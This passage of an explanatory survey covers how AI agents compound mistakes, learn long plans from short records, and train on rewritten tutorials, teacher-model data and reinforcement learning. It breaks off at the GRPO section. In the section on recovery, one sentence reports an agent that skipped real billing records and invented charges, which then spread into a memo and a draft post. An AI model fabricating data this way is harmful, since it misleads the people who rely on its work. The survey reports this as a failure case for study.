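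Asking ordinary models to reason in writing before each answer did not remove the effect. But Qwen3 models trained to reason through reinforcement learning had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim for a correct answer instead of a likely one. The models also did not refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, which may have reduced the influence of the mistakes. Hiding older turns helped other models too, but this works only when a task can continue without those turns.

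Reasoning also increased how much a model could do in a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers at once without it, but with reasoning GPT-5 could add 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy, and Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. These models were from 2025 and were all far weaker than the strongest ones now available. The result is strong evidence that a failure at 15 turns is not a fixed limit of language models.

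### Mistakes left in view

Later experiments suggest that reasoning models are less well protected from an earlier mistake when it concerns the problem they are still working on. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven reasoning models problems in mathematics, science and code, each with a wrong solution, and told them to check it before writing their own. On mathematics, most of the open models' scores fell by around 10 to 20 percentage points. GPT-OSS-20B, one of the open models, fell from 52 to 18 per cent on one set of difficult problems. The scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro fell only a little on most sets.

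Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a puzzle where players combine four numbers to make 24, the models' new attempts resembled the wrong solution in structure more than attempts made without seeing it did. Sinha's reasoning models could work out each total without their old answers, but these models had to read the wrong solution to check it. An agent revising a failed plan usually has to read the plan for the same reason.

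*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found the effect in small models that use tools. After a command failed with an error message, all six models tested became more likely to write the same command again. When they gave their single most likely reply, they wrote that exact command in 19 per cent of cases, up from 0 per cent before the failure. Most of the increase came from having the command's text in the context, whatever the message said about it. Simple copying may therefore explain some of what looks like a model inferring that its author is careless.

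*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports that adding errors to a model's earlier answers lowered its later accuracy more than correcting errors raised it. A model that does well on a problem may still do poorly on it when earlier mistakes are in view. *Pigeonholing* (2026) compared models' scores on problems with and without such mistakes and found that the two scores were closely related for Gemini 2.5 Pro but hardly related for GPT-4.1.

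### Recovery in real runs

In real work, agents' mistakes tend to cluster. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, examined 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, worked in a computer terminal or analysed scientific data. For the software and terminal tasks, they had labels marking each step as right or wrong. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0 per cent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 per cent after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 per cent.

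These figures rule out independent steps, but they do not show that the earlier mistake caused the later one. An agent may make several mistakes in a row because it has reached a hard part of the task, or because it has broken something that later steps depend on. Clustering also does not always make failure more likely. At the software rates, about 4.8 per cent of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If these errors were independent, about 25 per cent of runs of 28 steps, the average length here, would have no mistakes. With clustering, about 43 per cent would have none.

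Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs that contained a first mistake. Recovery depended heavily on feedback from the environment. In software repair, agents failed to catch the mistake by their own reasoning 76 per cent of the time, yet they solved 72 per cent of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages showed what was wrong. In terminal work, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19 per cent. The difference did not appear to come from the software that ran the agents. It fits the theory in one respect, since agents recovered best where observations revealed facts they would otherwise have had to guess.

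Some mistakes produce no error message. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 619 failed runs by agents using ordinary desktop applications. When they restarted each agent at various points after its own decisive mistake, GPT 5.5 completed the task in 21.7 per cent of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 in 23.7 per cent. These were hard cases because they came only from tasks the agent had already failed. GPT 5.5 completed 85 per cent of the full set of tasks when it started afresh.

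The agents could see only their 20 most recent screenshots. When they resumed 25 steps after the mistake, they could no longer see the screen where it happened, and none of the six models recovered without help. Telling an agent that it had made a mistake helped somewhat, and telling it where helped much more. Among attempts that had moved on to a different application, 67 per cent never went back to the one where the mistake began. In one run, an agent skipped seven real billing records and made up the charges instead. Fifty steps later, the false figures were in both a saved memo and a draft post, and correcting the post could not fix the memo or recover the real charges. An external memory could keep such records available, but an agent that doesn't suspect a mistake may have no reason to check it.

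## Controlled tests of learning long plans from short ones

Few texts follow a project in detail over a long time, but many show someone pursuing a goal briefly. A corpus might contain thousands of loan applications, forecasts and price negotiations, each by a different writer. If a model could combine such pieces into one long plan, the shortage of long records would matter much less. Outsiders can't settle this by studying commercial models, because they don't know which long records were in the training data. Several groups have instead built small artificial worlds and chosen every training example themselves.

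### Making things from recipes

In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) invented a world where an agent makes items by combining other items. The world has three domains (alchemy, livestock farming and electronics), each with 4,000 items in 200 categories. The categories form five levels, and items on the upper levels need ingredients from lower ones.

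One alchemy task is to make a starquench vial, a kind of Star Elixir. The model receives a list of nine items and their categories but no recipes, so it must have learned those in training. A Star Elixir needs a Ruby Matrix and a Unicorn Matrix. The model has neither, so it starts with the Ruby Matrix, which needs Nymph Gel and Quartz Solution. It lacks those too, but it has the two ingredients of Nymph Gel, so it combines them. The program returns what the model has made, or "You get nothing" if the combination was wrong, and the model takes its next step.

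Short tasks take one to five steps, middle tasks six to eight, and long tasks nine or more (up to twelve in the tests). The model had about 100 million parameters, which started at random values, so everything it learned came from these examples. Men and colleagues tested it on 160 tasks of each length in each domain, using combinations of items absent from its training data. The model had eight tries at each task, with up to 20 steps per try, and a try succeeded only if it produced the right item.

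### Adding a few longer records

Men and colleagues first trained a model to predict the next token in records of correct solutions to short tasks. These tasks included a one-step task for every kind of item that the recipes produce, so the model had seen each step that a longer task would need. It solved 93.12 per cent of short tasks within eight tries, but only 0.83 per cent of middle-length tasks and none of the long ones.

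They then trained other models with longer records added. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model solved within eight tries. The figure marked with an asterisk is the average for a single try, so the percentage solved within eight tries was at least that high.

| Records in training | Short tasks | Middle tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | 93.1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| All short, 5% of middle | 93.8 | 51.9 | 1.3 |
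| All short, 50% of middle | 93.8 | 54.6 | 1.5 |
| All short and middle | 98.3 | 87.7* | 2.7 |
| All short and middle, 5% of long | 91.3 | 47.3 | 11.5 |
| All short and middle, 50% of long | 98.5 | 90.0 | 78.5 |
| All short, middle and long | 99.0 | 88.3 | 71.9 |

The 5 per cent refers to the available records of each length, which is roughly 2,070 middle tasks or 855 long tasks, compared with about 301,500 short tasks. These few records raised success from 0.83 to 51.88 per cent on middle tasks and from 2.71 to 11.46 per cent on long tasks.

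A model that had seen every step could not join the steps by itself, which supports one of the sceptics' points. But their argument also depends on long records being too scarce for a model to learn from, and in these tests a small number of them made a large difference. Less encouragingly, training on records of one length did little to help with tasks of the next length. A model trained on every middle record still failed at nearly all the long tasks, although the shortest of these needs only one more step than the longest middle task.

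Success did not rise steadily as more long records were added. Middle success fell from at least 87.7 to 47.3 per cent when 5 per cent of the long records were added, and training on half of them gave a slightly better result than training on all of them. Chance differences between training runs may explain this, so the direction of the large jumps is more reliable than their exact size.

### How far this applies to text

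The records in this experiment were trajectories, like the baker's log. The experiment therefore tests how common long records need to be, but not whether stories could replace them.

The invented world is also much simpler than the baker's. A correct recipe always works, the model can see everything it owns, and nobody else acts in it. The baker had to change her plan when the miller didn't answer, so a dozen steps in this world are probably easier than a dozen steps in her plan.

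On the other hand, the model was tiny and was trained on nothing else. A large base model is also trained on assembly guides, proofs and bug reports in which each step builds on the last, and it may have learned from them how to join steps in general. A small model can also fail on longer tasks because it has to write out a longer chain of reasoning before its first action than any in its training data, which has little to do with goals.

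### Reasoning in the records

That reasoning was important. Before each action, the records listed the current goal, its recipe and which of the ingredients the agent had. If one was missing, making it became the next goal. Men and colleagues describe this as building a world model, a learned rule that predicts the next situation from the present one and an action.

Another model, trained on records of the same tasks that contained only the actions, learned faster at first but levelled off at a lower score. When the training included tasks of all three lengths, written reasoning raised average success per try by 9.4 percentage points on short tasks, 39.3 on medium ones and 45.8 on long ones.

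Much of this reasoning is the kind of agent state that stories leave out, so the result suggests that its absence from ordinary text hinders learning. But the reasoning also made the model's output about seven times as long, and some of the gain may have come from the extra computation this gave the model for each step.

Other records showed an agent picking ingredients with no reasoning and often getting nothing. When all the training records showed good decisions, the model succeeded in 79 per cent of tries, averaged over the three task lengths. When half of them showed poor decisions, its success rate fell to 26 per cent overall and under 1 per cent on long tasks. When two thirds were poor, it fell to 15 per cent overall, and the model solved no long tasks. A model that accurately predicts such records reproduces the poor decisions along with the good ones, and errors compound over a long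 task.

### What later training could repair

Men and colleagues then tried to improve these three models in two ways. One was reinforcement learning that rewarded only a finished item. The other was distillation, in which the model attempts tasks, a stronger "teacher" model gives its own probabilities for every token, and training moves the model's probabilities towards the teacher's. Both methods used only alchemy tasks for training, but the tests covered all three domains. The table shows the success rate per try, averaged over the three lengths, with separate figures for later training on short, middle and long tasks.

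| Decisions in the original records | Before | After reinforcement learning (short / middle / long) | After distillation (short / middle / long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All good | 79.3 | 79.4 / 79.0 / 79.2 | 77.6 / 77.9 / 78.2 |
| Half good | 26.1 | 36.2 / 39.6 / 38.5 | 42.7 / 41.4 / 41.3 |
| One third good | 15.2 | 22.6 / 14.9 / 13.6 | 33.6 / 34.1 / 33.8 |

When the model had been trained on good records, later reinforcement learning made almost no difference. Men and colleagues call it unnecessary in this case, although the model still failed about four in ten attempts at long tasks. They argue that the model didn't know particular recipes, and that the small adjustments made by reinforcement learning cannot teach them.

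Both methods helped the model whose training records were half good. Reinforcement learning on short tasks alone raised its success rate on long tasks, given eight tries, from 6.04 to 18.33 per cent. But the model had apparently seen long records before, including good ones, so reinforcement learning may only have taught it to prefer the better of two habits it already had, rather than to join short pieces into long plans.

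In the worst case, reinforcement learning on middle or long tasks failed because the model almost never finished one and so had almost nothing to learn from. Distillation still worked because a teacher gives guidance at every token, but the results depended on the teacher. Men and colleagues tried an equally successful teacher that made the same items from different ingredients. For the model with half-good records, distilling from this teacher lowered success within eight tries from 44.0 to 36.6 per cent overall, and from 45.6 to 7.5 per cent on middle alchemy tasks.

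In a further test, a model was trained with an alchemy teacher that laid out plans in a particular way. The model then used this layout more often in alchemy but did not adopt it in livestock farming, where its original records had never contained it. In this world, then, later training mostly selected and strengthened ways of planning that the model had already learned from next-token training.

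### Long recordings of people using computers

*VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained a larger model on recordings of real work. The researchers collected 39,000 YouTube tutorials in which people demonstrate software on screen. Their program detected each click or keystroke and identified what the person had clicked or typed, and GPT-5 wrote a short reason for each action. This produced 1.52 million steps. Recordings averaged 39 steps, and about one in seven had at least 50.

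They trained a 7-billion-parameter model that reads images and text on these recordings, and then on human demonstrations that other researchers had collected. They trained a second model on the demonstrations alone. On OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a real desktop computer, the second model succeeded 9.3 per cent of the time whether it could take 20 steps or 50. The first model succeeded 14.13 per cent of the time with 20 steps and 15.78 per cent with 50.

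Lu and colleagues conclude that long recordings teach a model to divide up a task and persist after setbacks, but the evidence is thin. The improvement amounts to about six of the benchmark's 369 tasks. The videos also added 26 billion tokens of training, so the model trained on them may have used the extra steps better because it was better at using a computer. A fairer test would compare that model with one trained on the same videos cut into short clips. Human reviewers also judged only 66 per cent of a sample of 500 labelled actions to be right. Even so, the result shows that a model can learn from records of other people's actions when somebody recovers what was on the screen and what those people did.

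### Joining skills through reinforcement learning

The strongest evidence that models can learn to combine skills comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They used next-token training to teach a model several functions that each change a string of characters. Reinforcement learning on simple combinations of these functions then taught the model to handle combinations it had never practised, including longer ones. The skill also carried over to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual steps. Next-token training on the same data had none of these effects.

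The model had to practise combining functions. When Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning on single functions only, the model got better at those but could not combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar result for mathematical skills, and *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports one for operations on lists and other data structures. In that study, practice on chains of operations also preserved or improved performance on single operations.

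Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can start this process by itself. *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended chains of two calculations to chains of three to five, but only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Without those examples, the training achieved nothing, even though the model knew the separate calculations. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' results.

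*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile them. Qu taught three small models two operations on five-digit strings, moving the first digit to the end and adding three to the first digit. Applied in that order, the operations turn 12345 into 23451 and then 53451. All three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem that combined them, even with 64 tries at each. Reinforcement learning left two of the models at zero and raised the third to 48 per cent. According to the logs, the third model had solved 6 out of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, and those rare successes gave reinforcement learning something to reward.

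A few worked examples could supply the first successes that reinforcement learning needs. After 100 examples of combined operations, one of the models that had been stuck at zero solved 6 per cent of the test problems per try, and reinforcement learning raised this to 45 per cent. With 300 examples, it solved 75 per cent before reinforcement learning and 99 per cent after. Reinforcement learning met the same limit in Men and colleagues' worst case, where it had almost no successes on long tasks to build on.

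The two kinds of training also seem to differ in how well the skills they teach generalise beyond the training examples. He and colleagues found that models given supervised training on worked solutions, a form of next-token training, did well on problems of the lengths covered in training but much worse on longer ones. Performance declined less with reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports that supervised training on combined tasks gave 90 per cent accuracy on familiar facts and combinations but 18 per cent on new ones. Reinforcement learning closed this gap only if the model had first mastered the separate skills. This is consistent with Men and colleagues' finding that middle records did not help with long tasks.

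Pre-training still affects what a model can learn through reinforcement learning. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, pre-trained a model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols. Reinforcement learning first made the single steps more reliable and then merged several of them into shortcuts, which the model reused. This happened only when pre-training had arranged the steps into procedures. Repeated next-token training on the model's own correct answers improved it at first, but the gains then levelled off.

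In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) used a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could solve larger puzzles than they had practised, but they learned solutions that divide into equal halves sooner than solutions that form one long chain. Many real projects are closer to a long chain, because each step depends on how the last one turned out.

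Most of these experiments used small models and exact, artificial tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) tested models with up to 30 billion parameters on chains of problems in which each answer is needed for the next problem. Training on chains of two problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40 to 69 per cent, and the largest model's from 58 to 78 per cent. Even without chains in this training, the models solved between 40 and 70 per cent of the three-problem chains, whereas Men and colleagues' model, trained only on short tasks, almost never solved a longer one. The larger models may have learned from their earlier, broader training how to carry a result from one step to the next.

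## Rewriting narratives and tutorials as records of action

Men and colleagues' small model learned from records that listed the goal, the ingredients in hand and the reason for each step. Ordinary text rarely includes all of these, but a language model can add what the author left out. Several groups now make training data this way from web pages, how-to articles and the histories of software projects.

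### What a story lacks

A training example for a policy has to pair an action with the situation in which somebody took it. Ou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Synatra*, an early method for turning how-to articles into training data for web agents, write the situation at step t as

sₜ = (i, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

Here i is the task, a₁ to aₜ₋₁ are the actions so far, and oₜ is what the agent can see now. The sentence "She spent the winter raising the money, and by spring the bakery was open" gives the task and the outcome. A rewriter would have to add five things to turn it into training examples.

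| What is missing | What the sentence gives | What a rewriter would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The situation at each step | The season | Her balance, her deadline and the replies she had received by that day |
| The available actions | Nothing | The lenders she could approach and the things she could sell, including those she left alone |
| The omitted steps | "Raising the money" | Each application, phone call and form |
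| The reason for each choice | Nothing | Why she tried a credit union after the bank, and why she sent a forecast with a guessed flour price |
| Failures and their repair | Nothing | The refusal, the unanswered message, and what she did next |

A language model could fill in the last column in seconds, but it would invent nearly all of it. The result could still be useful training data. The policy will have to work for other people with other lenders, so it matters much more whether the invented credit union behaves like real ones than whether this woman actually went to one.

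Hindsight can also spoil the record. The rewriter has read that the bakery opened, so it might have the woman skip four lenders and go straight to the one that will approve her loan. Nothing in her situation would explain that choice, just as nothing in the predictor's input explained why the expert always opened the box with the prize. *Trajectory2Gym* (2026), a method for making tool-use data, addresses this by using a step as a training target only if the history visible to the agent supports it.

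### Writing the thoughts behind a text

Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, add only the reasons. They treat a text X as the compressed result of unwritten thoughts Z:

p(Z, X) = p(Z) · p(X | Z)

In Andreas's account, a language model may infer a writer's hidden state somewhere in its network. Ruan and colleagues instead use four steps to put that state into words and train a model on it.

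1. A program splits each document into chunks of about eight sentences.
2. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a chunk and the three before it, then writes the background knowledge and reasoning that would lead from the earlier text to the new chunk.
3. The program places these thoughts before or after the chunk at random. With the thoughts first, the model learns to think and then write. With the thoughts second, it learns to work out the thinking behind a finished text.
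4. The model trains on the result with the usual next-token loss.

One of their documents explains principal component analysis, a way of summarising data. Its author tells readers to shift the data so that the average is zero, saying only that this step is necessary. GPT-4o-mini added the explanation that the calculated variances would otherwise partly reflect the average instead of the spread.

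Ruan and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write about 1.1 billion tokens of thoughts for 480 million tokens of mathematical web text. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on several versions of the data. Each training run used 8 billion tokens, which usually meant repeating the data. They then tested the models on MATH, a set of competition problems.

| Training text | Problems solved (%) |
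|---|---|
| The original text, repeated | 5.7 |
| 8 billion tokens of similar text, without repeats | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini's paraphrases of the original | 11.1 |
| Paraphrases with reasoning worked in | 19.4 |
| The original text with thoughts added | 25.4 |

The last three rows use the same source and rewriter, so the differences between them must come from the kind of rewriting. Spelling out the reasoning produced most of the improvement over plain paraphrase, and attaching the thoughts to the passages they explain produced a smaller part. When the researchers mixed the same thoughts with unrelated passages, the score was 22.4 per cent.

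The method is limited for long projects because each set of thoughts explains only one short passage. Ruan and colleagues call this structure "myopic" and doubt that it can capture the planning behind a novel or a large program. Their mathematical texts also contain no actions or feedback from an environment.

### A model that writes its own thoughts

Ruan and colleagues also wanted to rely less on GPT-4o-mini, so they had the model write thoughts for its own training. They first trained TinyLlama on 240 million tokens of text with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. The trained model then wrote four candidate thoughts for every chunk of a separate corpus of 1.92 billion tokens, and a program gave each candidate a weight:

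w = p(Z) · p(X | Z) / q(Z | X)

The first factor is the probability of the thought before the chunk is known, and the second is the probability of the chunk given the thought. Dividing by q, the probability that the model proposes the thought after reading the chunk, keeps a thought from being picked just because the model proposes it often. The program picked one candidate with probability proportional to its weight.

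Suppose the chunk is "She applied to a credit union". One candidate thought is "The bank wants a trading record, but a credit union may not." Another is "She will now apply to a credit union." The second makes the chunk nearly certain, but few people would think it at that point. Say the first has a prior probability of one in 1,000 and gives the chunk a probability of 0.2, while the second has a prior of one in 100,000 and gives the chunk a probability of 0.9. If the model proposes both equally often, the first gets about 22 times the weight of the second.

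The researchers trained a fresh copy of TinyLlama on the text with the chosen thoughts, used that copy to write new thoughts for the same text, and repeated the process. Scores on MATH rose for three rounds, and for a fourth when the researchers also fine-tuned each model on practice problems for the test. The models beat others trained on the raw text for the same number of tokens. Results improved when the researchers drew more candidate thoughts per chunk, up to eight. On easier word problems, scores fell in later rounds unless the researchers fine-tuned the models for them, but stayed above those of models trained on raw text.

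### How-to articles with invented screens

Ou and colleagues started with wikiHow, a website of illustrated instructions, and used GPT-3.5 to select about 25,000 articles on tasks that people can do entirely on a screen. They then turned the articles into examples.

1. A language model makes up a concrete case and rewrites the article as a short program, with a command for each action and comments that give the sub-tasks and reasons.
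2. For two consecutive actions, the model writes the web page that a user would see between them. The page has to show the effects of earlier actions and contain whatever button or box the next action needs.
3. The model predicts how the page will look after the next action. If nothing would change, a program discards the example.

One human-written article gives the steps for turning on Google Chat in the Gmail app on an iPhone: open the menu, tap Settings and tick the box next to "Chat". In the rewritten version, a user does this in a web browser for the account jane.doe@gmail.com. The model's instructions were to assume that every phone app has a web version, so the screen in the rewritten version may not exist.

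The researchers also worked in the opposite direction. They took real pages from a web archive and had the model invent a task, the actions that led to the page, and the next action. In a small test, a mixture of the two kinds of data worked better than the same amount of either alone.

They fine-tuned CodeLlama, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 99,920 examples that cost about three cents each. On WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites, its success rate rose from 0 to 6.28 per cent, about the same as GPT-3.5 but below GPT-4's 14.41 per cent. Current agents are far better than any of these. When fine-tuned on 9,000 examples from human demonstrations, CodeLlama completed no WebArena tasks, but with 9,000 synthetic examples it completed 4.56 per cent. The human examples covered a narrower range of tasks and did not show when to stop.

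Putting the tutorials themselves in a model's prompt helped much less. When Ou and colleagues gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model the three most relevant ones, its WebArena score rose only slightly.

Part of CodeLlama's gain probably came from learning the format. Before the training, about 95 per cent of its actions referred to something that was not on the page, and afterwards fewer than 1 per cent did. A model that cannot correctly refer to the buttons on a page will fail at every task, even if it knows the steps.

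The data also contain few failures, because the invented page always includes the button that the next action needs, and the last step removes actions that would have no effect. An agent trained on these examples therefore gets little practice with buttons that are missing or do nothing. Most of the examples are also short, with fewer than eight earlier actions.

### Conversations with invented tools

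Xu and colleagues call their method GEM. It turns web text into conversations in which an assistant uses software tools to help somebody.

1. A model selects the segments that describe multi-step workflows, about one in seven of those sampled.
2. A model lists the steps, notes any rules in the text, and designs a tool for each step, with named inputs.
3. GLM-4.6, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, writes the whole conversation at once, including the user's requests, the assistant's replies and commands, and the tools' outputs.
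4. A further rewrite makes the conversation harder, with more tools, vaguer requests and longer chains of commands.

A program then checks the format, and a second model rejects any conversation in which the assistant uses a value that nobody gave it.

One source text was about adding words to photographs, with font sizes from 8 to 96 points. In the finished conversation, the assistant asks which image to use, refuses a font size above the limit and suggests one within it, and switches to another printer when the first one fails. GLM-4.6 invented both printers and the failure. GEM therefore supplies failures and repairs as well as the other missing parts.

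Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models, with 32 billion and 8 billion parameters, on 10,000 conversations averaging 46 messages and 16 tool calls each. They tested both models on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which measures how well a model uses tools over a conversation. The larger model's score rose from 28.35 to 44.88 per cent, and the smaller model's rose from 18.00 to 30.25 per cent. The larger model scored 35.00 per cent when trained instead on 50,000 conversations that other researchers had built around existing tools.

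The fourth step accounts for much of the gain and also departs furthest from the source. Without it, the larger model scored 32.50, losing about three quarters of its gain, and the smaller model scored 26.00, losing about a third.

### Rebuilding the work behind a software change

Software projects keep good records of their work, and *daVinci-Dev* (2026) describes a way to use them. It starts with pull requests, though these omit most of the reading and testing behind a change.

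For each accepted change, a program puts the available pieces in the order an agent would see them: the reported fault, the full contents of the affected files before the change, and the edits in sequence. A large model, Qwen3-235B, adds a summary and expands unhelpful notes such as "fix". Unlike the screens in *Synatra* and the tool outputs in GEM, the files and edits here are real. The resulting dataset contains 68.6 billion tokens from up to 10 million changes.

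The reconstruction still relies on hindsight. The program uses the finished change to choose which files to show, so the records leave out the several irrelevant files that a programmer usually opens while looking for a fault.

The researchers therefore added a smaller set of real runs. They built working copies of projects with their tests and had GLM-4.6 attempt each task up to four times. They kept both the 18,500 runs that passed the tests and the 55,500 that failed, which totalled 3.1 billion tokens.

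They mid-trained Qwen2.5-72B, a base model, on this data and then fine-tuned it in one of two ways. The weaker fine-tuning used a small public set of agent runs, mostly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the stronger used GLM-4.6's passing runs. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix.

| Mid-training data | Weaker fine-tuning | Stronger fine-tuning |
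|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0 | 56.6 |
| Rebuilt changes | 46.4 | 58.2 |
| Rebuilt changes and real runs | not reported | 58.5 |

The rebuilt changes helped a lot when there were few later demonstrations, but only a little when there were many. The pattern was the same in a 32-billion-parameter model, where the rebuilt changes added 4.7 points with few demonstrations and 1.1 points with many. All these results come from one family of models and one benchmark.

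The models in the first row had no mid-training, so some of the improvement may have come from reading billions more tokens of code, in whatever form. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, controlled for this on a smaller scale. They took about 300,000 software projects and had a model from the Qwen3 family simulate a team planning each project and writing it file by file. Wherever the simulation read or wrote a file, a program substituted the real contents. Zeng and colleagues then trained Llama-3-8B on either the raw projects or the simulated records of building them, with the same number of tokens.

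Rebuilding made little difference when the source and amount of text were held fixed. The score on a test of the separate skills that agents need rose from 29.02 to 30.10. In another version, the researchers repeatedly revised the simulated thoughts, keeping a revision only if it made the real code easier to predict. The thoughts more than doubled in length in one part of the records, but the score was 29.65, so thoughts that make the code easier to predict are not necessarily better lessons in planning. The program also always substitutes the finished version of each file, so the simulated team writes every file correctly the first time and the records contain no debugging.

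### How much comes from the teacher

In all these methods, another language model, the teacher, writes much of the missing state. Sceptics can reply that the student is learning from the teacher and not from the text. GLM-4.6 could already work as an agent. If it learned to do so through reinforcement learning, its conversations reflect that training, and a student that learns from them shows only that next-token training can pass the ability on.

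*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) found that the quality of the teacher mattered more than any other factor it studied. Teachers are usually capable models. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) includes GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen3-235B in its table of such methods.

A direct test would have GLM-4.6 write 10,000 conversations without source text and compare the results. Xu and colleagues' main tests removed the fourth step and the check for invented values but kept the source text. They also compared two sources, and the choice hardly mattered. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 28.50 with conversations based on wikiHow and 28.38 with conversations based on general web text. A model smaller than GLM-4.6 wrote both sets, and its data were nearly as good as GLM-4.6's. But it had learned to write conversations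 from GLM-4.6's 10,000, so it was hardly independent of that model.

Some evidence suggests that students do not simply absorb the ability of the model that writes their training text. In *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) appended an imagined expert's analysis to each training document. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters did better on six of eight tests when a 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote the analyses than when a 7-billion-parameter model did, scoring 17.7 per cent instead of 11.7 on one mathematics competition. A student with 7 billion parameters also outscored the 7-billion-parameter writer on nine of ten tests. If students simply absorbed the writer's ability, a smaller writer should have made them worse, and they should not have outscored the writer.

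However, both writer models were small and had learned from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger and stronger reasoning model. All the student models were later trained on 350,000 of DeepSeek-R1's answers.

Ruan and colleagues' loop answers the objection better. After the first 240 million tokens, no stronger model took part. Each round added only computation and the student's own written thoughts about human text, yet the models kept improving for at least three rounds. Those later gains cannot have come from GPT-4o-mini's ability, although the student did first learn what to write from GPT-4o-mini's thoughts.

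The loop worked on mathematics, but none of these papers tested it on records of action, where it would face a problem that mathematics largely avoids. A thought gets more weight if it makes the text more likely, but the sentence about the bakery is equally likely after a loan in December and after the difficult January in the log. A model trained this way could become very good at inventing plausible accounts of the winter without learning which plans lenders accept.

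*daVinci-Dev* gives a rough estimate of how much human work adds to a teacher model's runs. With no fine-tuning afterwards, the 72-billion-parameter model solved 47.1 per cent of tasks after training only on runs from the teacher, GLM-4.6, and 54.8 per cent when the mixture also included rebuilt changes that people had made to Python projects. The extra 7.7 points may come from the human work, but the mixture also had about ten times as many tokens. When the stronger fine-tuning followed, training on the Python changes without the runs made no difference. The model scored 56.5 per cent with them and 56.6 per cent without any mid-training. Only the larger collection, which covered many programming languages, still helped after that fine-tuning.

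### Results that nobody invented

When one model writes both an action and its result, the result reflects only what that model predicts. If GLM-4.6 wrongly predicts that a command deletes a file, the output it invents will show the file gone, and the student will learn the mistake along with the false evidence for it. Ortega and colleagues' warning about training on a model's own text applies here, because nothing outside the model can correct the error.

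*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) builds this distinction into its agents' instructions. The agents must treat tutorials and simulated trajectories as hypotheses, which they may mark as feasible, rejected or unknown, but never as verified. Only a screenshot taken after a real action can verify that the action worked.

Real runs also include failures, whereas every rebuilt change in *daVinci-Dev* came from work that a project had accepted. Three quarters of GLM-4.6's runs ended with failing tests, and these runs record the agent's mistakes, the error messages that followed, and its attempts to respond. *daVinci-Dev* found that mid-training produced a model able to act without fine-tuning only when it included GLM-4.6's runs, although they supplied only a few billion tokens and the rebuilt changes supplied over 40 billion. This result doesn't show whether the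 benefit came from the test feedback or from the teacher, GLM-4.6, which chose the actions.

Feedback of this kind is much scarcer than text. *daVinci-Dev* estimates that public projects contain about 300 million pull requests, while one automated effort to turn pull requests into tasks with working tests had produced 21,336. Feedback is even harder to obtain outside software, where an attempt can't always be repeated from the same starting point. GLM-4.6 could attempt a software repair four times from the same starting point, but a lender who has rejected a weak forecast will remember it when the next one arrives.

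## Training on trajectories and outcomes

*daVinci-Dev* trained one model on another model's recorded attempts. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts. It chooses each step with its earlier steps and their real results in its context, and its score depends on the final outcome.

A model might practise raising money for a bakery in a simulated town. By its fifth action, its context includes its own email to the bank and the bank's refusal. If it gets long sums wrong, lenders reject its forecasts, and its scores stay low until it happens to use a calculator. Those scores provide information about the model itself, which human diaries could not. Learning from its own results also removes, at least in theory, the main cause of self-delusion.

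### The policy gradient

Let hₜ stand for everything in the model's context before step t, which means the task, its earlier actions and their results:

hₜ = (task, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁)

The training procedure tries to raise J(θ), the average score r over the model's own runs. The direction in which to adjust θ is called the policy gradient:

∇J(θ) = E[A · Σ ∇ log π(aₜ | hₜ)]

Here ∇ stands for the change in θ that raises a quantity fastest, and E for an average over runs. A is the advantage, or how much better a run scored than a baseline. The adjustment makes every action in a run more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative.

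This sum and the next-token loss both use the logarithm of a probability, but here the model wrote the actions itself, whereas the text in next-token training was usually written by others. The next-token loss also counts every token equally, while A makes the weight depend on whether the attempt succeeded. Developers usually leave tool outputs out of the sum, so the model learns how to respond to a bank's letter without learning to write one.

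The average covers only runs that the model actually produces, so the formula cannot strengthen an action that the model never tries.

### Comparing attempts at the same task

A common way to calculate the advantage is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt competes with the others:

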